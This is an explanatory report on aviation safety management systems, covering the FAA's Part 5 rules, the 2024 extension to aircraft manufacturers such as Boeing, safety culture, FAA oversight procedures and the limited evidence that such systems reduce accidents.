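# Safety management systems for aircraft manufacturers and Boeing's implementation

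## What a safety management system is

A safety management system (SMS) is a formal, organization-wide system for managing safety risk and checking that risk controls work. Aviation companies use one to find hazards before they cause an accident, assess the risk each hazard carries, reduce that risk where it is too high, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, has required US airlines to have an SMS since 2018, and a 2024 rule gives aircraft manufacturers until 28 May 2027 to implement one. Boeing adopted an SMS before any regulation required it to, and the FAA accepted that system in 2020.

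The legal requirements are in Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, *Safety Management Systems*, whose current text is online in the government's eCFR. Part 5 calls for a "top-down" approach with four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. It specifies what a company must achieve but not how. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Part 21 Type and Production Certificate Holders* (2024), an advisory guide for manufacturers, allows for both a one-page policy posted in a small workshop and standing committees at a large corporation. Part 5 also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so each company writes its own criteria. Two manufacturers can therefore comply with very different systems, and an outsider learns little from the fact that a company has the required paperwork.

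A manufacturer with an SMS still needs the same approvals as before. A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design. Before issuing one, the agency must find that the product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the notice containing the new rule, quotes this test from the statute. A production certificate is the approval to manufacture a product to its approved design.

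Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA permits a unit of a company's employees to do some certification work on the agency's behalf. Members of the unit must act independently of their employer while doing this work, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which came from a review of Boeing that Congress ordered in 2020.

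### The four components and what each produces

The safety policy is a signed document in which the company sets its safety objectives, commits resources, tells employees how to report hazards, and defines the behavior that will lead to discipline. It must also include a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. The objectives must be measurable. The FAA's guide rules out "We will strive to be the best" and suggests measures such as the time the company takes to investigate an employee's report.

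The signature must come from the accountable executive, who has final authority over the certified operations and controls their money and staff. A safety director who does not control the budget would not qualify. The company must also decide which managers may accept which risks. In the guide's sample arrangement, a process owner can accept a low risk, a department manager or safety committee a medium one, and a high risk goes to the accountable executive.

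In safety risk management (SRM), a company assesses risks and adds controls where the assessment shows they are needed. Part 5 requires a company to do this when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one, develops an operating procedure, or learns from its own monitoring that a hazard exists or a control has failed. Staff first describe the system's purpose, surroundings, and procedures, the people and equipment it needs, and its connections to other systems. They then use that description to list what could go wrong.

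Safety assurance produces data. Managers monitor day-to-day work and changes in the conditions around it. Auditors check whether people follow written procedures, while a separate and usually independent evaluation shows the accountable executive how well the operation and the SMS itself are performing. The company investigates accidents, incidents, reports of non-compliance and hazard warnings from outside. It must also give employees a confidential way to report problems without fear of reprisal. The FAA warns companies against the common habit of handling each report or audit finding on its own, because complaints about five different aircraft may have a single cause that nobody will notice unless the complaints are read together.

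Safety promotion covers training and communication. Training varies with the job. A process owner needs to know how to analyze risk and assess a system, whereas an aircraft assembly technician, in the guide's example, might need training only in how to report a concern. The company must also make sure employees know about the SMS policies, processes and tools that affect their work, and explain why it has taken a safety action or changed a procedure.

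### The loop from hazard to control

Three definitions in Part 5 hold the process together. A hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. Risk combines the predicted severity and likelihood of a hazard's potential effect. A risk control is a means of reducing or eliminating the effects of hazards. The work then runs in a circle:

1. Staff identify a hazard.
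2. They work out what accident or incident could follow from it.
3. They estimate how severe that outcome would be and how likely it is.
4. A manager with the necessary authority decides whether the company can accept the risk.
5. If the risk is too high, staff design a control and estimate the risk again as if the control were in place. They do this before anyone introduces it.
6. The company introduces the control, monitors it, and returns to an earlier step if the results disappoint.

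The FAA's 2024 notice illustrates the circle with an example in which a technician on an aircraft production line unknowingly uses a miscalibrated tool to complete an assembly. Later, an airline's pilots notice minor but repeated problems with the flight controls and tell their managers, who report the hazard to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the problems to the tool. It then corrects the calibration process, inspects tools more often, identifies which delivered aircraft the tool may have affected, and sends maintenance instructions to all operators.

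The FAA attaches no numbers to this story, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the tool is a wrench that leaves a joint in the flight controls too loose. Workers used it on 200 aircraft, and one in ten left the factory with a loose joint. Those 20 aircraft each make 1,500 flights a year. A loose joint comes apart once in 100,000 flights, and one such failure in ten ends in the loss of the aircraft. The expected number of accidents per year is then

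20 × 1,500 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 0.03,

or about one accident in 33 years.

To place that result on a scale, the company must define its likelihood levels. Suppose it counts an accident expected once in 10 to 100 years as "remote", once in 100 to 10,000 years as "extremely remote", and anything rarer as "extremely improbable". The grid below is the sample risk matrix from the FAA's guide, rearranged so that rows show severity and columns show likelihood.

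| Severity | Extremely improbable | Extremely remote | Remote | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | medium | high | high | high | high |
| Hazardous | medium | medium | high | high | high |
| Major | low | medium | medium | high | high |
| Minor | low | low | medium | medium | medium |
| Minimal | low | low | low | low | low |

The loss of an aircraft is catastrophic, so even a remote chance of it is a high risk. Under the sample arrangement, the accountable executive decides whether to accept that risk. An analyst might instead have rated the minor but frequent trouble that the pilots reported. That would have been a medium risk, which a department manager could have accepted. To prevent this mistake, the guide specifies that severity and likelihood describe the accident a hazard could cause, not the hazard itself.

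Suppose the manufacturer has all 200 aircraft inspected, and inspectors find and fix 95 percent of the loose joints. The expected rate falls to 0.0015 accidents a year, or one in roughly 670 years. That likelihood is classed as extremely remote, but the risk is still high on the matrix because the outcome would be catastrophic. The engineers then add a second inspection by a different team, which finds 95 percent of the joints that the first team missed. The rate drops to one accident in about 13,000 years. The risk is now medium, and a safety committee could accept it with both inspections in place.

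This answer depends heavily on the assumption that the two teams miss different joints. If both use the same method and struggle to reach the same corner of the aircraft, the second inspection adds much less than the calculation implies, and the matrix won't show the difference. The FAA acknowledges in the guide that risk analyses often rely on expert judgment, and it tells companies to use their own or the industry's data where they can get it.

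The analysis so far covers only aircraft already in service. The guide recommends a separate analysis of the system that produced the fault, in this case the factory's calibration process, so that future aircraft do not have the same problem. In the FAA's example, the remedy is better calibration and more frequent tool inspection. Suppose auditors return six months later and still find badly calibrated tools. If technicians have been skipping the new inspections, the company has to make sure they do them. It does not need a new risk analysis, because it has already judged the risk unacceptable without the inspections. If technicians have inspected every tool on schedule and the tools have drifted anyway, the control does not work, and the company must return to risk management and design a better one.

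The FAA presents an SMS as a proactive alternative to learning from accidents. The example fits that description only partly, because the SMS prevents a crash but starts to work only after faulty aircraft have reached customers and pilots have felt something wrong. A more preventive version would begin in the factory, with a routine check of the tool or a technician reporting that the wrench feels odd.

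### How an SMS differs from a quality management system

Calibrating tools is ordinary quality work, and aircraft manufacturers had quality systems long before they were required to have an SMS. The FAA's *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (2009) advised them on how to develop and maintain these systems. A quality management system (QMS) checks whether each product conforms to its approved design. An aircraft with a loose joint does not conform, and if the quality system releases it anyway, the industry calls this a quality escape.

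An SMS covers the wider question of whether the design, the factory or the organization itself creates risk. If the approved drawings specify a joint that is too weak, every aircraft that matches them will pass its quality inspection and still be dangerous. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group, a body of aviation regulators that includes the FAA, wrote in *Safety Management System and Quality Management System Relationship* (2018) that an SMS may anticipate safety problems even when a company complies with its standards and specifications. According to the group, quality auditors tend to compare the output of a process with its specification, while safety analysts also look at unwanted events, including ones that have not happened yet, and at whatever could contribute to them.

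The word "risk" also has a different meaning in the two systems. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, has required companies to address risk since its 2015 edition, but the ISO standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which covers lost sales as well as aircraft accidents. A company can therefore hold an ISO 9001 certificate and manage its risks diligently without having an SMS.

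In practice the two systems overlap. Both depend on audits, root-cause investigations, training and measurable objectives. Quality data may reveal a safety risk, and quality auditors can use safety data to decide which processes to examine most closely. SM ICG advises companies to build an SMS on their existing quality procedures where possible. According to the FAA, most manufacturers already have many of the necessary pieces, though these may cover only part of the company or be disconnected from one another.

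The miscalibrated tool falls in this overlap. A good quality system might have caught it, traced the cause and fixed the calibration process without an SMS. The SMS adds an estimate of the accident that the loose joint could cause, a rule about who may accept that risk, and a way for an airline pilot's complaint to reach the people who control the tools.

### Safety culture

Much of this machinery runs on information that employees can choose to keep to themselves. The technician with the odd wrench has to believe that a report will lead to something other than trouble. Safety culture is the usual name for the shared habits and beliefs that decide how people in an organization treat safety, and the most widely used account of it comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* appeared in 1997. Reason's model has five components:

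- In a reporting culture, people are willing to report errors and near misses, including their own.
- In a just culture, they know where the line runs between an honest mistake and reckless conduct, and trust managers to respect it.
- A flexible culture lets decisions pass to the people with the relevant expertise when circumstances demand it.
- A learning culture draws conclusions from what has happened and makes the changes that follow.
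- In an informed culture, the people who run the system know what currently makes it safe or unsafe.

Reason thought an organization could build such a culture deliberately, through practical measures applied over a long time, and doubted that the shock of a bad accident would produce one. The FAA and NASA use the five components, and the Expert Panel's report notes that Boeing has adopted them too.

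Some of the components have a counterpart in Part 5. The confidential reporting channel supports a reporting culture, and the policy on discipline supports a just culture. A company can set up a reporting channel in a few weeks, but it cannot order employees to trust it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, says in its *Safety Management Manual* that an organization that has implemented every safety management requirement but lacks a positive safety culture "is likely to underperform".

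The claim is plausible, but it rests on judgment in a guidance document rather than on measurement. It is also hard to test. ICAO holds that effective safety management also strengthens safety culture, so when a company is strong in both, it is hard to tell which came first.

### How airlines came under the rule and manufacturers did not

International standards for SMS began with airlines. In March 2006 ICAO set a standard requiring its member states to make every international airline establish an SMS. It later gathered its safety management standards into Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which was published in July 2013 and took effect that November. The Annex now covers aircraft design and manufacturing alongside airlines, maintenance, air traffic services, training organizations and airports. Its latest revision applies from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's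 *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026). Each state has to write ICAO standards into its own law before they bind companies.

In July 2009 the FAA asked for comments on whether to require airlines, manufacturers, repair stations and training schools to develop an SMS. A year later Congress ordered the agency to require one for airlines and set a deadline. The FAA later explained that it withdrew its broader proposal and focused on airlines to meet that deadline. The rule therefore left out manufacturers because of the timetable, not because anyone had concluded that they did not need an SMS. In October 2014 an advisory committee with industry members urged the FAA to extend the requirement to design and production companies.

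The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), published in January of that year, created Part 5. The rule took effect on 9 March 2015 and gave airlines three years to put a complete system in place. By 2018 all of them had one that the FAA found acceptable. At that point Part 5 legally required airlines to look for hazards in their operations, but it placed no equivalent duty on manufacturers such as Boeing. They could only volunteer, through a program that the FAA's certification service set up in 2017.

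A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The approved design relied on one sensor, so a factory inspector comparing the aircraft with its drawings would have had no reason to object. An SMS is meant to find this kind of hazard, but it might still have missed it, because the engineers running the analysis could have misjudged how severe or how likely the outcome was. In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and several foreign regulators recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to have a system safety function, such as an SMS, that was independent of their design organization.

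Congress went further in December 2020, directing the FAA to require an SMS of every company that holds both a type certificate and a production certificate. The FAA did so in the 2024 rule. European rules for design and production companies had applied since March 2023.

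## What the 2024 federal rule requires of aircraft manufacturers

Congress set several parts of the 2024 rule in advance, in section 102 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 27 December 2020. It told the FAA to require manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS) and to keep that requirement consistent with ICAO's standards. Each SMS had to include a confidential channel for employee reports and a code of ethics that put safety first. Manufacturers also had to send the FAA a summary of the reports at least twice a year.

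Section 102 also called for feedback from airlines and pilots, so that the "operational assumptions made during design and certification remain valid" (quoted by the FAA). For example, an engineer might assume that a pilot will recognize a certain malfunction within a few seconds. If pilots take longer in service, the manufacturer needs to find out.

The FAA published its proposal on 11 January 2023 and received 186 submissions by the 11 April comment deadline. The final rule followed on 26 April 2024 and took effect on 28 May. It went well beyond what Congress had ordered by also extending Part 5 to charter and commuter airlines and to air tour operators. The FAA expected the rule to apply to about 65 design and production companies, 1,848 charter and commuter operators and another 715 air tour operators, at a combined cost of $47.4 million a year. Much of the argument over the proposal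 came from operators with only a few aircraft.

### Which manufacturers the rule covers

Part 5 applies to a design or manufacturing company in any of four situations:

- It holds both a type certificate and a production certificate for the same product.
- It holds a production certificate for a product and has a license to use another company's type certificate for it.
- It is applying for a production certificate for a product whose type certificate it holds or licenses.
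- It holds a type certificate and lets another company manufacture the product under a production certificate.

A product here is a complete aircraft, engine or propeller. Boeing holds both certificates for its airliners, so the rule covers it. Section 102 applied only to holders of both certificates, and the FAA added the licensing arrangements under its general authority over aviation safety. Without that addition, a company could have designed an engine and licensed the design to a separate factory, and neither would have needed an SMS.

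The FAA added "for the same product" to the final rule to exclude companies that only modify products or make parts for them. A supplemental type certificate approves a change to an existing design, such as new equipment in a used helicopter. Its holder does not need an SMS, and neither does a company whose production certificate covers only parts. Such companies may adopt one voluntarily, according to the FAA's *Implementation Plan Approval, Verification, and Evaluation of Safety Management Systems* (2024), also known as Order 8120.24, which instructs agency staff.

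The rule also does not cover most foreign designers. The FAA can validate a type certificate from another country's regulator, and the proposed rule would have covered a foreign company that licensed such a design to an American factory. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer pointed out that the FAA would then be regulating a design organization that answers to another country's regulator. The FAA replied that it had never intended this, and it excluded such companies in the final rule. A foreign company that obtains an FAA production certificate and builds the product itself still needs an SMS.

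Leaving out the parts makers was more contentious. The FAA had asked in its proposal whether to include every holder of a design or production approval, and the Canadian and European regulators favored wider coverage. Some commenters argued that excluding companies that make safety-critical components left a gap in the rule. The FAA answered that nobody had supplied data on the benefit of including them, and that it lacked the information to justify doing so. It said it might return to the question in a later rule.

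The Aviation Suppliers Association expected the requirements to reach parts makers anyway, through their customers' contracts. A supplier to several manufacturers might then have to satisfy several versions of an SMS, which would cost much more than running one of its own. The FAA replied that manufacturers already impose quality requirements on their suppliers, and that some suppliers could join its voluntary program. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, since customers could still insist on their own versions even if the FAA had accepted a supplier's SMS.

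### Describing the company and planning the system

A manufacturer begins with an organizational system description, which must summarize its aviation-related processes and activities, the function and purpose of its products, the environment in which it operates, and the people, equipment and facilities it needs.

The FAA also proposed requiring this description from airlines, but dropped that requirement because their existing operating documents already contain the information. It kept the requirement for manufacturers because existing regulations made production certificate holders describe how they organize quality work, but had no comparable requirement for type certificate holders. A company might therefore have concluded that an SMS covered only production, not design. The FAA expects the description to cover design, certification, production and the continued safety of aircraft in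 service. Including design matters because hazards can originate there, as happened with the 737 MAX software that relied on a single sensor.

The FAA had proposed requiring companies to list every outside party that contributes to the safety of their products. Engine makers Pratt & Whitney and GE Aerospace objected. The FAA conceded that a large company's list could run to thousands of names, most of which would never be involved in a hazard, and removed the requirement.

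The next requirement is an implementation plan that explains how the company will meet each part of the regulation, through existing or new procedures. Tiernan (2024), in an FAA briefing for manufacturers, described it as a plan combined with a gap analysis, which compares what a company already does with what Part 5 requires. The company must also show the FAA the information behind the plan on request.

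### The accountable executive and the "highest priority"

Part 5 makes one person, the accountable executive, ultimately responsible for safety performance. This person has final authority and controls money and staff. The executive must regularly review safety performance and order action when it is substandard, and must also appoint enough managers to coordinate the SMS, help identify hazards, monitor risk controls and report on what needs to improve.

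The Small UAV Coalition, a drone industry group, asked why a company could not divide the accountable executive's functions among specialists such as a chief financial officer and a head of human resources. The FAA kept the single post. A company may hire an outside firm to develop an SMS and even to run parts of it, but a contractor cannot serve as the accountable executive.

The code of ethics drew stronger objections. It must apply to all employees, including officers, and make clear that safety is the organization's highest priority. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), which represents companies that use business aircraft, argued that companies are not in the business of manufacturing safety and that the highest priority of any business is to survive by maximizing profit, balanced against appropriate control of risk. NBAA and the manufacturer Piper Aircraft preferred to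 call safety a "core value". Two manufacturers' associations, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), worried that "highest priority" might create a new standard of care, which courts use to judge negligence. They suggested that companies put compliance with the applicable safety standards first.

The FAA had little room to compromise on the phrase for manufacturers, because it comes from section 102. The agency chose to extend the code to airlines and other operators, partly to avoid implying that only some aviation companies should put safety first. It denied that the code creates a new standard of care or performance requirement, and said that a company need not write it as a separate document. It also said that where safety conflicts with other considerations, "safety must not be compromised".

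That last statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of Part 5. The agency accepts that risk in aviation can't be eliminated and expects companies to reduce it to an acceptable level. A manager who accepts a medium risk because the remedy would cost too much has weighed safety against money, and the regulation allows this as long as the manager has the authority and the risk meets the company's criteria. The code may help an employee who wants to challenge such a decision, but an inspector can do little with it beyond checking that the company has adopted it and applied it to everyone.

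### What counts as a hazard

The 2015 version of Part 5 defined a hazard as a condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an aircraft accident. The FAA proposed to bring this closer to ICAO's definition by covering objects as well as conditions, and incidents as well as accidents, and by replacing "could foreseeably" with "with the potential to". An incident is an event short of an accident that affects, or could affect, the safety of an aircraft's operation.

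GE Aerospace and Pratt & Whitney said that the proposed definition of "hazard" might lead companies to spend resources on minor matters at the expense of serious ones. The Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA) objected that many incidents are entirely beyond a manufacturer's control. The FAA kept incidents in the definition, reasoning that the same conditions usually produce both incidents and accidents. For example, whatever leads two aircraft to pass dangerously close could also lead them to collide. But the FAA agreed that "potential" was too open-ended and went back to "foreseeably", even though the US definition now differs from ICAO's.

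The change gives companies a workable boundary, but it also lets a manufacturer argue after an accident that nobody could have foreseen the failure. That argument is difficult to judge fairly in hindsight.

The definition also excludes ordinary workplace safety. Phoenix Air Group, an operator, said that its own SMS treats a puddle of oil on a hangar floor as a hazard. A company may include such hazards in its SMS, but the FAA will oversee only the parts of the system that concern aviation safety.

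A manufacturer must carry out safety risk management only when certain events occur. These events are the same as in the airline rule, and one of them is the revision of an existing system. Moving an aircraft assembly step to another part of the factory would probably count as a revision.

The 2024 rule added one item that the company must consider in its analysis: the system's interfaces, or the points where it connects with other systems, organizations or people. In the factory example, the analysis would have to include the handover between the two teams as well as each team's work. Some commenters complained that they do not control what other organizations do. The FAA replied that a company has to consider outside parties in its analysis but need not compel them to take part.

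### Warning other companies

Before 2024, an SMS dealt mainly with risks inside one organization. A company that finds a hazard in its operating environment must now notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of its knowledge, could address the hazard or reduce the risk. Interfacing persons are only those who contribute to the safety of the company's own products or services. For an aircraft manufacturer, they are usually suppliers of parts or engineering services and would not normally include a competitor.

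The FAA illustrates the duty to give notice of hazards with the example of an air ambulance company whose helicopter nearly flies into the ground. The company discovers that the volume of the terrain warnings fluctuates, so crews can sometimes barely hear them. It checks the wiring, finds no damage and calls the helicopter's manufacturer, which explains that a previous owner had the warning unit installed under a supplemental type certificate. The company then traces the unit's maker, removes confidential details such as the pilots' names from its report, and sends the maker the notice.

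In this FAA example, the company has no duty to tell other operators whose helicopters carry the same unit, because those operators contribute nothing to the safety of its own flights. They depend on the maker to pass the warning on. A company with a mandatory SMS must investigate the hazard notices it receives, but holding a supplemental certificate does not bring the maker under Part 5, so the maker might have no SMS to process the warning. Other regulations on reporting defects still apply to it.

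Most commenters who addressed hazard sharing supported it but worried about who else would see the information. Federal law protects certain safety information that companies voluntarily give the FAA from release under the Freedom of Information Act, but that protection ends once a regulation makes the report mandatory. The FAA confirmed that hazard notices would lose this protection if the agency itself were the party able to address the hazard, although it would still redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information. If a notice goes to another company, the FAA cannot stop that company from publishing it, and the agency suggested non-disclosure agreements.

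Rather oddly, the law's protection for a report to the FAA depends on who can fix the problem. If a manufacturer must warn a supplier about a faulty part and chooses to tell the FAA too, its report to the agency is voluntary and therefore protected, but the same information would lose that protection if the FAA were the one that could fix the problem. The agency expects this difficulty to be rare, because a company can usually describe a hazard without revealing secrets. Where it cannot, the FAA thinks the company is probably in the best position to fix the problem itself. That assumption seems less safe in aircraft manufacturing, where the aircraft maker and a component maker may each hold only part of the relevant technical information.

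### Confidential reports from employees

Part 5 has required a confidential reporting channel since 2015. The new text adds that employees must be able to use it "without concern of reprisal for reporting", which the FAA says it had always intended. A company can still act if a report reveals a deliberate, malicious act, because the separate policy on discipline remains in force. The FAA gives willful disregard of company procedures as an example of conduct that may deserve punishment.

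A company may also accept anonymous reports, but the FAA does not require this because investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions.

Every six months, a company that holds both certificates for the same product must send the FAA a summary of the reports it has received from employees. Commenters warned that employees might be less willing to speak up if they thought a regulator would scrutinize them. MARPA said it was unclear what the agency was supposed to do with the summaries. GAMA and AIA thought preparing them could cost a company close to $100,000 a year. The FAA doubted the figure because companies have to review and analyze the reports anyway. The agency said it had to include the requirement because Congress had mandated it.

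The summaries may help the FAA notice that reports on one subject are increasing, or that suspiciously few come from a large factory. How much the FAA can learn will depend on what the companies include, because Part 5 does not specify a format or level of detail.

The public will learn less, because Congress specifically protected the summaries from disclosure. The FAA did not require summaries from other kinds of company because the protection would not have applied. The U.S. Code does allow disclosure of information stripped of everything likely to identify the people or companies that submitted it. Outsiders might therefore see figures for the industry, but could not use them to judge Boeing.

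### Monitoring, training and records

A manufacturer must review its safety assurance data against its own safety objectives, with the accountable executive taking part, and correct the deficiencies it finds. Each company chooses its objectives, so one that sets easy targets can meet them all.

Part 5 requires employees to learn about the SMS only as it relates to their own jobs. To meet this standard, a mechanic probably needs to know how to report a hazard, but may not need to be able to explain what an SMS is.

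The FAA requires companies to keep four kinds of records for different lengths of time:

| Record | How long the company must keep it |
|---|---|
| Results of safety risk management | As long as the risk control remains relevant |
| Results of safety assurance | At least five years |
| Each person's SMS training | As long as the company employs the person |
| Safety communications and hazard notices | At least 24 months |

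Canada's regulator warned that keeping safety communications for two years might not be long enough to reveal trends in hazard reporting. The FAA answered that the two-year period applies only to the communications, and that the company must keep the underlying risk analysis for as long as the resulting control is in place. This preserves records of hazards that the company analyzed and controlled, but a warning that someone read and dismissed could be discarded after two years.

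Part 5 also requires an emergency response plan where one is necessary. The FAA does not ordinarily expect manufacturers to need one, because they seldom respond to the emergency itself, though they may help investigate an accident.

### One rule for small and large companies

The same duties apply to an airliner manufacturer and to a small company that makes one type of light aircraft, but each SMS must suit the size, scope and complexity of the organization. The FAA had proposed to delete the sentence requiring this because it thought the rest of the rule made it unnecessary. It restored the sentence after GAMA, AIA, the Canadian regulator and others asked it to.

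The FAA's example of a small organization is an air tour company with four pilots and two helicopters. A pilot reports an unmarked power line across a canyon on the tour route. The company looks up the line's position, decides that the risk of hitting it is unacceptable, changes the route, and tells the other pilots by memo. Someone then checks that the flights follow the new route. The company can keep all the records in a notebook.

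The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, thought the proposal gave too little detail of this kind. It suggested that the FAA compile a list of the methods that organizations of different sizes use. Another commenter doubted that an SMS would help a maker of hot-air balloons much. The FAA maintained that even small manufacturers would benefit.

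The restored sentence requires more of a company as large as Boeing. A notebook would not suit Boeing's size or complexity, and the FAA suggests that large organizations may need databases and several layers of analysis and decision-making. But Part 5 does not define how elaborate a system must be to be appropriate, so FAA staff have to decide when they review each system.

### The deadlines in the United States and Europe

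The final rule required existing manufacturers to submit a plan by 28 November 2024, six months after the rule took effect, and requires them to fully implement the system by 28 May 2027. The proposal would have required the plan by 27 December 2024 and implementation within another year. Companies and associations asked for as long as 48 months to finish. Under Section 102, manufacturers were expected to adopt an SMS within four years of the law's enactment, or by the end of 2024, about 29 months before the final rule's deadline.

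New manufacturers follow a different timetable. The FAA will not issue a production certificate until the applicant submits an SMS implementation plan, but the applicant has 36 months from submission to carry it out. A company can therefore start manufacturing aircraft before its SMS is complete.

In Europe, the SMS requirement for design and production organizations began to apply on 7 March 2023, with full implementation due by 7 March 2025, more than two years before the American deadline. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had warned the FAA that extending the US deadlines might delay alignment between the two sets of rules. Some manufacturers are also subject to EASA's requirements, so they needed an SMS before the US rule made one mandatory.

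Commenters asked whether international companies would need two systems. NBAA argued that the code of ethics, the sharing of hazard data and the system description all went beyond ICAO's framework. The FAA replied that governments can add requirements when they write ICAO's standards into law, and that Part 5 includes every element of the framework. According to the FAA, a company that complies with Part 5 also satisfies ICAO's standards. A system built for Europe may not satisfy Part 5, so the company would still have to check the American additions.

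As of 27 August 2025, the FAA had not amended any section of Part 5 since the 2024 rule, and manufacturers still had until May 2027. On 9 June 2026, Part 5 still had the same list of sections.

### How the FAA checks compliance

Order 8120.24 divides the FAA's work into three steps. A team with at least one inspector and one engineer first reviews the implementation plan, normally within 60 days. The team approves the plan if it describes an adequate means of meeting Part 5; otherwise, the company revises and resubmits it.

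The second step, verification, normally takes place within six months after the company's deadline. The team uses yes-or-no questions to confirm that the company has written its system description and developed the necessary policies, processes and procedures. The team may do this on site or remotely. The company receives the questions beforehand. It must show the team the relevant information but does not have to hand over copies.

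The team evaluates the SMS 12 to 18 months later, after the company has had time to use it, to check whether it operates as Part 5 requires. If a manufacturer finishes on the last permitted day and the FAA uses all the time the order allows, this evaluation will not happen until May 2029. A company can ask for earlier or phased reviews if the FAA has enough staff.

In both verification and evaluation, a "no" answer to any question leads to corrective action and another review. After the legal deadline, a "no" also counts as non-compliance, which the agency handles through its enforcement process. The team finishes only when it can answer "yes" to every question and has recorded its reasons. A letter announcing that a company has completed its evaluation therefore doesn't show how many attempts the company needed.

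Companies already in the FAA's voluntary program wanted to know what credit they would get. In October 2023, the program had 30 design and production companies, and the FAA had accepted the safety management systems of five. The FAA ruled that acceptance does not replace the duty to meet Part 5, so Boeing's 2020 acceptance does not exempt it. But FAA teams may copy answers from earlier voluntary reviews into the new questionnaires instead of asking the questions again. Some of the evidence for a new "yes" may therefore be old, since the order sets no age limit on the earlier data.

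Several commenters, mostly concerned with charter operators, doubted that the FAA had enough trained inspectors to oversee so many new systems. The agency pointed to its training and updated guidance. It later issued *Safety Management Oversight of Design and Production Approval Holders* (2025), which took effect on 29 September 2025 and covers the oversight of manufacturers with a mandatory SMS or a voluntary one that the agency has accepted.

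Large companies often hold several kinds of approval, which different branches of the FAA supervise. A manufacturer might also own a repair station, for example. The FAA's *Flight Standards Service and Aircraft Certification Service Acknowledgment and Continuing Oversight* (2026), or Order 8000.379, in effect since 6 March 2026, covers companies that choose to run a single corporate SMS across such activities. These companies must have one accountable executive and meet the Part 5 requirements for each approval. The order recommends that they make safety data accessible and communicate hazards throughout the organization. The Flight Standards Service and the Aircraft Certification Service must tell each other about systemic failures and meet every year to coordinate their oversight.

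The FAA can send a manufacturer separate letters for its implementation plan, its verification and its evaluation. According to a note in the order, none of these letters approves the SMS itself. A manufacturer with all three can accurately say that the FAA approved its plan and completed both reviews, but not that it has an FAA-approved SMS.

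## Research on whether safety management systems reduce accidents

An FAA review can establish that a manufacturer has an SMS and uses it, but not that the SMS reduces accidents. When the FAA extended Part 5 to manufacturers in its 2024 rule, it acknowledged "the lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates under SMS". It relied instead on an analysis of past accidents, reports from companies in its voluntary program, and the shared opinion of regulators, investigators and industry advisers that these systems improve safety.

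### The FAA's estimate of costs and benefits

Manufacturers account for only $4.9 million of the rule's estimated annual cost of $47.4 million, and that amount includes the FAA's administrative costs. The FAA asked a few volunteer manufacturers what their systems had cost, calculated an average per employee, and applied it to the others. It expected only minor extra costs for companies that already had a voluntary SMS, as Boeing did.

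The estimate covers the cost of building and running an SMS but not of fixing the hazards it identifies. Phoenix Air Group told the FAA that some of its fixes had cost nothing, while others had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per aircraft. A manufacturer that has to redesign a part and replace it throughout the fleet could spend far more on that fix than on the SMS.

The FAA did not put a dollar value on the benefits. Its method would have multiplied three quantities:

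annual harm from accidents × share of that harm an SMS could address × probability that an SMS would prevent it

The FAA looked at 1,954 accidents from 2015 to 2019 that killed or seriously injured someone. It identified 50 in which a safety management system (SMS) could have reduced the risk: 35 involved charter and commuter operators, 4 involved air tours, and 11 involved the design or production of aircraft. The agency called the probability that an SMS would be effective "uncertain" and did not estimate it, so the analysis does not show whether these systems reduce accidents.

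In its 2023 proposal, the FAA had instead calculated how much harm the rule would need to prevent to justify its cost. For manufacturers, it would need to prevent four serious injuries a year, or five if fixing hazards raised compliance costs by a quarter. This is a very low threshold. At the $8.9 million per life saved that the FAA used in its 2015 airline rule, preventing one crash that would have killed 150 people is worth about $1.3 billion, enough to cover the manufacturers' estimated costs for some 270 years. An SMS could therefore be worth its cost even if it rarely prevented harm. But the same calculation would justify almost any inexpensive measure that might prevent a crash, so it is not evidence that an SMS prevents crashes.

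In 2015, the FAA had made a stronger claim, listing 123 airline accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010 that an SMS might have mitigated, down from 172 before it took account of comments. It estimated the rule's benefits at $205.0 million to $472.3 million over ten years and its costs at $224.3 million, so the low estimate of benefits was less than the costs. The FAA based the range on examples of what airlines might do about their hazards, not on any observed fall in accidents.

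### Judging accidents in hindsight

The FAA's accident lists depend on judgments about what a company would have done differently with an SMS. The 2023 proposal includes an example from manufacturing. In June 2015 a single-engine aircraft lost power and crashed after the coupling that drove its alternator failed, killing the pilot and two passengers. The engine maker's instructions had not warned that a badly tightened coupling could stop the engine. Investigators found that the company had received six warranty claims about the coupling in the preceding five years, and an FAA database held ten reports on it. According to the FAA, a company with an SMS would have investigated the claims, analyzed the reports and discovered that its instructions were inadequate.

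An SMS might have prevented the crash, but the six warranty claims that mattered were easier to identify afterward. The engine maker received them over five years among all its other warranty claims, and the FAA did not know the total. Someone would have had to notice the pattern, realize that it could lead to engine failure and not just alternator failure, and persuade the company to act. An SMS makes each of these steps more likely, but the FAA writes as if they would all have happened.

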